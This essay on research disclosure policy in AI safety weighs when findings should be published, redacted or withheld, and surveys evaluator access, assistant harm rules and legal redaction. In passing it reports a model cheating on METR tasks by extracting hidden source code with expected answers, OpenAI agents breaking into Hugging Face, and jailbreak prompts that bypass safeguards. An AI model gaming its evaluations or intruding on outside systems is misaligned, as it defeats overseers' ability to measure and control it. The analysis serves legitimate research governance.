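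Conjecture's policy covers only information that could directly help someone build more capable AI, such as code or a theory that makes training faster. It excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. But it covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a published technique, because outsiders might then pay more attention to that technique, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Employees who are asked directly should admit that a policy stops them from answering. An outsider can therefore learn that Conjecture has secrets but not what they are, much as Flyorov learned that the physicists had secrets.

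Anthropic reportedly decides case by case whether to publish research, and treats no area as safe to publish in general. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases.

A policy's default matters most when a group doesn't have time to review all its results. Suppose a group has 100 results, five of which would do harm if published, and can review only 20, chosen at random. Keeping the other 80 private would withhold about 76 harmless results, while publishing them would release about four harmful ones. Keeping them private is then better only if the average harmful result does more than 19 times as much damage as the average harmless one does good. MIRI, which is concerned with human extinction, might well accept that. A group that studies flaws in safety tests would need a reason to think that ratio applied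 to its own results.

### Attackers and competitors

The colleague who objects to publishing the flawed safety test worries about misuse. MIRI, Kosoy and Conjecture worry mainly that AI will become more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. Kosoy wrote that the group to withhold results from was "precisely the broader AI community", rather than the general public. People call both risks information hazards, but precautions that suit one can be useless or harmful for the other.

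The right precaution depends on the risk, and private warnings are the clearest case. A researcher who fears that fraudsters will exploit a weakness in a model should tell the model's developer first, because the developer can repair it, but if the fear is faster AI progress, the developer is exactly the person who shouldn't be told. Leaving out the details may stop an unskilled attacker, but a large laboratory may need only the idea. A developer can also sometimes patch a weakness, while nobody can reverse the progress once everyone has learned to train models faster.

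People also disagree about whether faster AI progress is harmful. Almost everyone agrees that fraud is bad, but many people think more capable AI would bring better medicine sooner. A group that withholds a result because it would speed up AI is therefore relying on a contested view of the future, and it should say so instead of just calling the result dangerous.

One commenter on Kosoy's post suggested a rule for results that help with both safety and capability. The rule assumes that things go well if alignment research reaches one threshold before capability research reaches another, and that nobody knows where either threshold is. A small contribution then improves the odds if its ratio of alignment progress to capability progress is higher than that of future research as a whole.

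For example, suppose the world produces 1 unit of alignment research for every 10 of capability, dangerous AI arrives at 90 units of capability, and safety requires 10 units of alignment. At that rate, alignment reaches only 9 units by the time dangerous AI arrives. If someone publishes a result worth 2 units of alignment and 10 of capability, the remaining 80 units of capability bring 8 more units of alignment, for a total of 10, which is just enough for safety. If the result is worth only half a unit of alignment and 10 of capability, the total is 8.5, which is worse than if nobody had published it.

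A reply pointed out that future research includes the researcher's own later work. Suppose that each year the world adds 1 unit of alignment and 10 of capability, and she adds 1 of each, for a total of 2 and 11. A result worth 1.2 units of alignment and 10 of capability has a better ratio of alignment to capability than the rest of the world's work. But publishing it would bring the danger about eleven months closer, and in that time she and everyone else would have produced about 1.8 units of alignment. That is more than the 1.2 units gained, so she should withhold the result.

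Nobody can measure these units, and MIRI's example of probability theory suggests that a result's effect on capability may take years to appear. The rule is still useful for showing that "it also helps capability" is not enough reason to withhold a result, just as "someone could misuse it" isn't.

### Different amounts for different readers

A policy can also specify how much information each reader gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer could tell the outside evaluators who check its models for dangerous capabilities. It describes three levels of disclosure for each of four subjects. The table gives the levels for two of the subjects.

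| Level | The developer's own tests | The developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Brief statements about the tests, such as whether any results conflicted | A list of safeguards, types of incident tracked and known vulnerabilities |
| Substantial | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | The design of the filters and their measured performance |
| Comprehensive | Full reports and transcripts | Direct access to the filters and to the data for training refusals |

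The flawed safety test shows how much an evaluator could learn at each level. At the minimal level, she would learn that a model had passed. At the substantial level, she might notice the apology rule, if the developer had thought it worth describing. At the comprehensive level, she could read the transcripts and see the model apologise and then supply what someone had asked for. A developer that hands over only a list because it fears leaks therefore prevents much of the checking it invited the evaluator to do. Charnock and colleagues call an undetected danger a false negative, and reducing false negatives is one of their main reasons for supporting wider access.

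Charnock and colleagues also describe the risks of giving evaluators access. The data for training refusals includes requests designed to get past a safeguard, which would help attackers if they leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with accounts that expire, monitored rooms and logs of who opened which file. They suggest the lowest level of access for a minor update to a model, and the highest for a large jump in capability or when the decision to release depends on the results. But the developer usually chooses the level, and it may lean towards sharing too little because a leak mostly harms the developer, while a missed danger mostly harms the public.

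Evaluators can do little with information they don't have time to study. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to risk models, which trace how an AI system could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each step is. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. For example, the public might learn which kind of safeguard reduces the estimated risk most, while a government laboratory would see the estimated chance of success at every step. Participants also wanted legal protection for people who disclose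 a risk before a remedy exists, because they might otherwise say nothing.

Workshop participants thought that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its numbers, and less sensitive. Yet the workshop report also lists structural components among the things to reserve for trusted bodies. Both can be true if some parts of the structure are more sensitive than others, but whoever applies the scheme will have to decide which. The recommendation to share risk models in tiers rests on the participants' judgement and a comparison with software flaws, and nobody has tested whether it prevents misuse.

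### An AI-search paper that gives its reasons

Authors sometimes include a dual-use statement in a paper, explaining how someone could misuse the research and why they published it anyway. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually detailed one. The researchers tested whether ordinary people could get their own posts cited by AI search services, which answer questions from web pages and cite their sources. They published posts about a concept they had invented, and eight of the ten services they studied cited them within seven days. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research topic, and one service cited one of those posts within an hour.

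Liu and colleagues concede that a manipulator could use their results, particularly their account of which websites the services prefer to cite. They give three reasons for publishing. Firms already sell this kind of manipulation. The measurements should help defenders, who need them to decide what to fix, more than manipulators, who can already hire those firms. And without the measurements, researchers, developers and policymakers couldn't judge how serious the problem is.

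The first of these is an argument from counterfactual possession. Six of the 13 marketing firms that Liu and colleagues surveyed advertised placing posts on several websites, and the $14 purchase shows that at least one could deliver. This is good evidence that manipulators can buy the method, but it doesn't show that they already had the measurements. The claim about defenders is plausible but less certain, because Liu and colleagues describe their suggested defences as untested. Their remaining reason would justify publishing anything, since withholding a finding always leaves somebody without evidence. It fails the earlier test in much the same way as the objection does, and it supports publication here only because the other two reasons limit the harm.

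The researchers won't release their templates for writing posts or any other tools that would make manipulation easier, but they may release summary measurements after a review. They also reported their findings to all ten services, six of which acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem, but the people responsible for fixing it heard about it directly.

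### Rules for what an AI assistant may say

The developer of an AI assistant has to decide in advance how it should answer millions of people, some of whom want to cause harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic lists several things that should affect how heavily a possible harm counts:

- how likely the harm is;
- how severe it is, and whether anyone could reverse it;
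- how many people it would affect;
- whether the information is freely available anyway;
- whether the model would cause the harm directly or only help someone else to do so.

Consent matters too, so potential harm counts for less if it would affect only the person asking. Claude should then weigh the harm against the benefits of answering. Anthropic adds that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, because refusing also has downsides. This directly contradicts the idea that nobody should do anything that could help someone else cause harm.

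Anthropic suggests estimating how likely harm is by imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. The model usually can't identify the sender, so its response works as a policy for all of them. Suppose each honest person gains 1 unit from an answer. If one of the 1,000 is an attacker who could use it to do 5,000 units of harm, the model should refuse, because the harm outweighs the 999 units the others would gain. If instead 900 people want to misuse the answer but each could do only 0.05 units of harm, the total harm is 45 units and the 100 honest people gain 100, so the model should answer. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion without these numbers, saying that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one person in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most people would.

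Anthropic thinks Claude can explain which household chemicals are dangerous to combine and why, because most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the facts are easy to find. It wants Claude to be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making something dangerous, even if the person could find them elsewhere. The availability of information is therefore a reason to answer, but not a decisive one. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse serious help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate purpose, such as vaccine research.

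Anthropic uses a similar list for its own decisions. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* adds two criteria, how long a harm would last and how feasible it is to mitigate.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts severity first and prohibits anyone from ever using OpenAI's models to facilitate critical or high-severity harms, which include terrorism, child abuse and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. It ranks its rules by authority, and neither customers nor users can override those at the top. If two of the top rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. In products such as ChatGPT, though, OpenAI also wants people to have easy access to reliable safety-critical information, so refusing isn't always the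 cautious choice.

Secondary accounts of earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec show how OpenAI treated information that people already have. An unofficial repost of a news report on The Verge Today quotes a version that by default allowed information "generally easy to find online". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises a later version, which restricted information hazards but let the model transform, for example translate, hazardous material the user had supplied. The reasoning is presumably that a user who already has a text gains less from a translation than from the text itself, which is less convincing when the user can't read the original.

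Both documents state what a company intends. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the rules are poor evidence of what a model will do with a particular request.

A researcher who publishes a paper is also setting a policy for everyone who might read it, and she could imagine 1,000 readers in the same way. But an assistant can respond to the wording of a question and to what the person has already said, and its developer can change the rule later, while a paper permanently gives every reader the same text. Anthropic also tells Claude that it isn't the last line of defence, because the company and its customers have other safeguards. A published paper has fewer safeguards, which is a reason to be somewhat stricter about what goes into it.

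### The criteria by source

The table shows how these sources treat seven criteria. A dash means that no source in that column gives the criterion a clear role.

| Criterion | Research groups | Studies and disclosure schemes | Assistants and their developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Kosoy: cover extreme cases even if they are rare | Charnock and colleagues: more access when a model's capabilities jump | Anthropic: how bad and how widespread; OpenAI: no help with the most severe harms |
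| Directness of use | Conjecture: code, techniques and specific theories that speed up training | Liu and colleagues: publish measurements, hold back tools | Anthropic: more caution with step-by-step instructions |
| Novelty | Conjecture: even interest in a known technique can be secret | Liu and colleagues: firms already sell the method | Anthropic: less weight if freely available |
| Availability of a fix | — | Liu and colleagues: notify the services and suggest defences | Anthropic: feasibility of mitigation |
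| Defenders' need | MIRI: a specific expected safety benefit | Charnock and colleagues: evaluators need detail to find hidden dangers | Anthropic: value to everyone else who asks |
| Reversibility | Conjecture: nobody can take back public information | — | Anthropic: whether anyone can undo the harm |
| Narrower disclosure | MIRI: share with selected groups | Jackson and colleagues: details for trusted bodies only | Anthropic: help with part of a request, and say so |

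The research groups' column has a gap because those groups worry about faster progress, which a patch doesn't address. A safety team that copied Conjecture's policy to deal with misuse would therefore have no guidance on when to warn a developer. "Reversibility" also has two senses in these policies. Conjecture applies it to the disclosure and Anthropic to the harm. Only Anthropic's sense helps anyone choose between findings, because harm might be reversible but disclosure never is.

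None of the sources gives weights for its criteria. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, which overlap with many of these criteria, have no weights either. Two careful people could agree on how every criterion applies to a finding and still disagree about whether to publish it. The criteria are most helpful when nearly all of them support the same decision.

### An inflated safety test

The criteria mostly favor publishing the finding that a safety test counts apologies as refusals. The harm comes mainly from people trusting the test's scores, so everyone who relies on the old scores needs to know about the flaw. The maintainers can fix the scoring quickly. Attackers would gain little from the paper and could find the flaw themselves.

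A narrower disclosure would be enough for a short time. The researcher could warn the maintainers and the developers of the worst-affected models, publish a few weeks later, and withhold the harmful answers, as Liu and colleagues withheld their templates. If the maintainers don't reply, she has little reason to wait much longer.

The research groups' policies lead to the same result. Conjecture's policy doesn't cover the finding, because correcting a test doesn't help anyone train a more capable model. MIRI's policy would keep the finding private by default, but the safety benefit is specific enough to justify releasing it.

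### An unpatched flaw in a deployed model

Suppose instead that the researcher finds a prompt that bypasses a popular model's safeguards and gets it to help with serious crimes. Severity depends on what the model can do, and it may be high. The finding is also very direct, because an attacker could copy the prompt and use it within a minute. Only the developer can change the model or its filters, so the developer needs the details far more than the public does.

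She should therefore report it privately. Some developers have made this easy. Anthropic, for example, runs private programmes through which outsiders report flaws in its models, and users can also report ways around its safeguards. If the same words work on several companies' models, she needs to warn each company, and each warning makes a leak more likely. She should also set a publication date, for the same reasons that apply to software flaws.

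What she publishes on that date depends on how fully the developer has fixed the weakness. If the developer has removed it, she can explain it fully, though other models may share it. If the developer has only made it harder to exploit, she could report the type of weakness and how often the attack worked, without giving the exact words. Customers can use that to decide whether to add their own protections, and most would learn nothing more from the exact words.

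The answer changes for a model with open weights, because a patch can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to warn people sooner about the weakness in general terms, and a stronger reason to withhold the words that exploit it, perhaps permanently. A researcher who followed the 90-day rule for software would wait for a repair that can't reach everyone, then publish those words, which are the most dangerous part.

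### A method that mainly raises capability

Suppose the researcher, while studying how to monitor a model, finds a way to train models with half the computing power. Criminals would get little from it directly, since few of them train large models. The method isn't a fault that someone could fix, and nobody needs it for defence, although it would let safety researchers with small budgets run more experiments.

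Novelty matters most. If several laboratories already use the method, her paper would mainly help those that don't and might have little effect on how fast the leading models improve. If nobody else has thought of it, publishing it could help everyone build more capable models sooner. Withholding it would delay that only until someone else found the method.

The narrower disclosure that worked for the other two findings fails here, because telling the leading developers privately would give the method to the people who could use it to speed up AI while hiding it from everyone else. Under Conjecture's policy, the project would be secret from the start and shown only to people on a list. A better option may be to publish the work on monitoring and leave out the training method, if the monitoring results make sense without it. Mentioning the omission would tell competitors there is something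 to look for, but not mentioning it could mislead readers who try to repeat the work and can't understand why it costs them twice as much.

A company that found the method would probably keep it secret to save money, whatever it thought about safety, so its silence would not be evidence of caution. The researcher's decision depends on whether she thinks faster progress is dangerous at this point, and the criteria can't settle whether it is. If she thinks it is, the case for withholding is fairly strong, since hardly anyone needs the method to prevent harm. If she thinks more capable models will do more good than harm, she has no reason to withhold it.

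## Who decides, and how restriction is abused

Suppose the researcher with the flawed safety test works for a company that sells one of the models with an inflated score. A manager reads her paper and tells her the company won't publish it because it would help attackers. He may have gone carefully through every criterion, but he may also have noticed that the paper would embarrass the company a month before a big sale. Outsiders can't tell which consideration led to his decision, because the best evidence of how dangerous the paper is would be the unpublished paper itself.

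It is easier to notice when a company is wrong to publish a finding than when it is wrong to withhold one. If it publishes something reckless, critics can read it and say so. But suppose it withholds 20 findings a year, 15 of which would have done no harm. If it never releases any of them, nobody learns that it was wrong three times out of four, and it will probably apply the same standard the next year.

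### Millidge's case against strong secrecy norms

In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this lack of feedback makes secrecy norms go wrong even when everyone means well. He accepted such norms when he entered AI alignment but turned against them after seeing how they worked. He still thinks that someone who finds a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

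Millidge describes a person who has an idea that seems dangerous. She doesn't intend to pursue it, so she has little reason to search the literature thoroughly. She doesn't test it either, partly because people around her look down on work that makes AI more capable. And she can't ask critics about it without revealing it. She therefore never finds out that the idea is old, or that it doesn't work. Millidge writes that people have often told him such a secret, and that he recognised something that had been in print for years with mixed results. Academics rarely publish failures, so even if an idea isn't in the literature, several doctoral students may have tried it and given up.

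Suppose that 100 ideas look dangerous to the people who thought of them, but only five are both new and effective. People who test their ideas learn to distrust their first impression, while those who withhold them all untested will believe they had 100 dangerous ideas and conclude that such ideas are easy to come by.

Status makes the abuse of restriction worse, because someone who claims to hold a dangerous secret appears both clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the claim is inflated. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an asset, so its price stays too high. Within an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and the highest-ranking people usually decide what counts as a secret.

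Millidge adds that cynical people can exploit these secrecy norms deliberately. A leader can defend a questionable decision by citing reasons too dangerous to share. They can also stop employees from comparing notes, making it harder to notice a pattern of bad behaviour, and use the secrecy rules to threaten a whistleblower with dismissal.

All of this rests on what Millidge saw, and he gives no names or counts. His sample is also skewed, since it includes only ideas that somebody told him about. It would miss the secrets that people guarded best, perhaps because they really were dangerous. But if people misjudge their own untested ideas, we should expect some inflation even without his sample.

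Millidge would accept a claim that an idea is hazardous only with strong empirical evidence for all of the following:

1. It advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community doesn't already know it.
4. It has no implications for safety and would only make AI more capable.

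These conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, and they are hard to meet. A small group often can't afford to test an idea at scale, so people could freely share many untested ideas, and nobody could make one secret again if it turned out to work. Requiring equally strong evidence for every idea makes sense only if most of them are harmless, which Millidge believes they are.

The conditions also fit the worry about faster AI progress but not the worry about misuse. A prompt that gets a popular model to help with serious crimes doesn't advance capabilities and has obvious implications for safety, so it fails the first and fourth conditions. Yet the researcher clearly shouldn't post it. To apply his conditions to misuse, we would have to replace the first with whether the finding substantially helps attackers, and drop the fourth. The conditions about evidence and novelty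 carry over well, since it still matters whether the prompt works and whether attackers already have it.

### What trusted reviewers can supply

The usual reply is that someone who keeps a finding secret can still get feedback by showing it to a few trusted people. Millidge answers that this group would soon have too many requests to handle, and that most of the insights a field needs come from people outside any such group.

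The workload is probably manageable. If 200 researchers each submit one idea a month and a review takes two hours, the reviews take 400 hours a month, or about two and a half full-time jobs. A few reviewers can also catch many rediscoveries. If each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of recognising an idea that is already in print, and their reading doesn't overlap much, the chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. This would correct much of what Millidge complains about, especially if the reviewers also counted the claims that turned out to be old or wrong, which might make people more careful about making them.

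His other answer is stronger. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his early work, and Millidge argues that Einstein would have discovered nothing if physicists had circulated their results only among professors at elite universities. He makes the same point about AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current boom in AI. If researchers had shared later advances only with the experts of that year, most of the people who have since contributed would never have entered the field. Reviewers can tell the researcher whether her idea is dangerous, but if only they see it, the field loses the work that thousands of strangers would have done with it.

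How much this matters depends on the finding. When a theory could be extended in many directions, most of the harm from restricting it is that strangers can't build on it. Restricting a single prompt that bypasses a safeguard does little harm of this kind, because the developer needs the prompt and hardly anyone else would build on it. The flawed safety test falls between the two. Three reviewers could confirm the apology rule in an afternoon, but they wouldn't know about the hospital that is using the inflated scores to choose a model.

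Someone also has to choose the reviewers. If the manager picks three people who report to him, they may share his assumptions and his interest in the sale, and three people who all make the same mistake are no better than one. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also depends on people making independent errors.

### Safety, trade secrets and reputation

People who withhold a finding about AI usually have one or more of three reasons. All three can lead to the same redacted paragraph, but they justify different things.

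| Reason | Whom disclosure would harm | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | People whom an attacker could hurt | A plausible attacker and a route from the finding to the harm |
| Trade secrets | The company and its investors | Signs that rivals lack the information and would profit from it |
| Reputation | Whoever made or tolerated the mistake | Nothing that would justify hiding a danger from the people it affects |

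Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, since a company that can't keep its methods secret has less reason to invest in them. But the loss from disclosure falls on the company and shouldn't count as a danger to the public. Trade secrets also call for different precautions. A company can let a regulator or an evaluator read its training methods under a confidentiality agreement and still allow them to publish their conclusions.

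A company's reasons for withholding a finding are hard to separate when several apply to the same fact. Suppose a model lies to its users because of the way its developer rewarded it during training. Customers need to know that it lies, and other developers need to know why so that they can avoid the same mistake. But explaining why would also embarrass the company and could show rivals how it trains its models. If the company removes the explanation, readers can't tell whether it did so to protect its training methods, to avoid embarrassment, or both.

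NIST, the US standards institute, left one study unpublished without stating a reason. In October 2024, AI researchers at a security conference in Virginia took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Over two days they found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. WIRED revealed in August 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the exercise but never released it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

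NIST could have had a safety reason to withhold the report, because some of the 139 failures might have helped attackers. But that would have justified only removing the working details and telling the makers of the systems, not withholding the rest. According to WIRED, the exercise also revealed shortcomings in NIST's own guidance for testing AI systems. Organisations that rely on the guidance could have used that finding, and it would have been of little use to attackers. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were, because the number alone shows little about their severity.

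Missing test results are hard to interpret too. Suppose someone checks 100 model releases and finds published safety results for only four. Some developers of the other 96 may have concealed their results, but others may have run no tests, which is a different failure, or tested a model once and then released many small variants of it. Whatever the reason, customers would have no published test to examine for most of the models.

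### Who controls an evaluator's report

Outside evaluators are supposed to solve the problem of managers judging their own company's secrets. They see what the public can't and report on it, but their usefulness depends on who controls the report.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October, cites two people with knowledge of the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, one person said.

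Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them until they have established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

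These statements do not specify who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can let the evaluator publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it, and fewer people will then believe the conclusion.

The companies do have reason to worry about trade secrets, because evaluators who work inside one laboratory could carry its methods to a rival. Reuters reports that two measures are under discussion. Employees would watch the evaluators as they work, and evaluators could not work at two laboratories at the same time. Barring evaluators from working at a rival protects secrets without affecting their report. Having an employee in the room is more of a problem, because staff may speak less frankly about safety in front of a colleague.

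In June, before the new promises, METR (2026) reported on its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the published text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

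The main result of that evaluation shows how much influence such a right could give. METR estimated the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The last figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. A company with the power to approve the text could have asked METR to publish only one, and the report would still have contained no false statements.

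A company can influence a safety report without having the power to block it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The non-profits also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

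Good editors suggest changes of emphasis, and OpenAI's suggestions may have improved the report. But METR and Redwood also said their judgement calls were shaped by a concern that a developer might not invite outsiders after the next serious incident. This gave them a reason to be gentle that had nothing to do with the evidence. Readers can't tell how much it affected the text without comparing the drafts. An evaluator could ease this doubt by publishing a list of the changes the company requested, with confidential details removed.

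More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Reuters, these include independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September also calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

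### OpenAI's terms in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one, Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information that comes only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

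These terms let readers see where OpenAI has withheld evidence, though they don't stop it from doing so. This is much better than leaving the gaps invisible. If a reader learns that Apollo's conclusion about secret sabotage depends on three redacted pages, she can trust that conclusion less, which gives OpenAI some reason to redact less.

Access is the weaker part. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Another assessor, Transluce, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR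 will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. thezvi welcomed the work but noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Limits on scope are harder to detect than redactions, which readers can see on the page. The contracts help readers detect these limits only if the assessors list what they couldn't examine, which Apollo has said it will do.

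Evaluators may also be short of time. During the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

### Dismissals over sensitive information

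At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

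The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say more specifically what they had done.

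Either side could be right, given the information that is public. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak, and it can't always describe the leak without repeating it. But Millidge warned about this situation, in which a secrecy rule lets an employer dismiss someone for a reason that nobody outside can examine. An arbitrator could read the messages in confidence and say whether they broke the policy.

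Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals could lead cautious colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong to talk less with outside evaluators, because they can't tell which conversations are safe. The three said in their letter that this was already happening. Fewer conversations would reduce what the new assessors can learn, whatever their contracts allow.

### Navaie's procedure for restricting a finding

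Most of these disputes arose because nobody had to write down a reason in advance. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research that includes a procedure for withholding results. Its default is openness, and a restriction is an exception that somebody has to justify. The code starts with a "disclosure ladder" of four levels, a version of the tiered disclosure in other policies:

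| Level | What researchers release | How it could apply to the flawed safety test |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, methods and overall results | The paper, the corrected scores and the scoring program |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without details that would help an attacker | The paper without the requests that worked best |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result | The models' full answers, for another testing group |
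| L3, delayed release | The existence of a restriction and its rationale now, the material later | A notice now, and the names of the weakest models after repairs |

A committee decides on each restriction. Its members include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but the committee still needs a named external reviewer if the study claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If anyone will use the study to justify deploying a model, a standing body that records minutes makes the decision, as with the boards that approve medical experiments.

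The committee has to complete and sign a form with five elements:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the harm is and how large it would be;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the risk;
4. which level of the ladder applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

Navaie writes that a missing element is "itself a reason to withhold approval of the restriction". The manager who said that the paper would help attackers has supplied only part of the first element, so under this rule he couldn't restrict it. He would have to describe an attacker, estimate the harm, explain why removing a few details wasn't enough, and name a date, which would be awkward if his real reason was the sale.

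A public log records what category of material the committee withheld, at what level, until when, and who signed the decision. Anyone can challenge a restriction's scope, the committee's independence, or a restriction that has continued past its end date. A challenge goes to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

Navaie treats lightly the risk that attackers will learn from the log that something exists, as Flyorov did from the missing physics papers. Keeping the entry vague helps, but an expert might still guess a lot from a category and a name. For most findings the risk seems worth taking, because people can't challenge a decision they have never heard of.

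Under the rule, a form with no threat model fails, but one with a far-fetched threat model can still pass. The procedure also doesn't say who appoints the reviewers. Navaie intends the ladder to cover commercial confidentiality as well as information hazards, yet the form is only about misuse. A company that wants to protect a training method would have to leave the first element blank or invent an attacker. A separate form for trade secrets would remove the temptation to invent one.

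Nobody has tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions. Navaie tested the code's accompanying scoring system on eight well-known alignment papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed with Navaie on 83% of the 24 scores. This suggests that two people can use the system consistently, but not that it measures anything important. In a separate pilot, Navaie alone assessed ten papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, while nine discussed their limitations in some detail. With so few papers, the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28%.

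None of this work involved a real committee deciding whether to withhold a real result. Navaie plans to compare research groups that adopt the code with groups that don't, and says that until then the code is a proposal, "not a validated intervention". An easier first step would be to give several committees the same past cases, such as the H5N1 papers, and see how often they agree.

### What the law lets developers leave out

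Navaie's code is voluntary, but some laws now require the largest AI developers to publish safety documents, and these laws need rules on what developers may remove. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it, but it helps them show that they comply with the AI Act.

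| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, or confidentiality under other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, and sensitive commercial information |
| Public explanation | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits | No stated duty | No stated duty |
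| The full text | The developer keeps it for five years | State officials may see it on request, except for what federal law protects | The EU's AI Office receives fuller versions |

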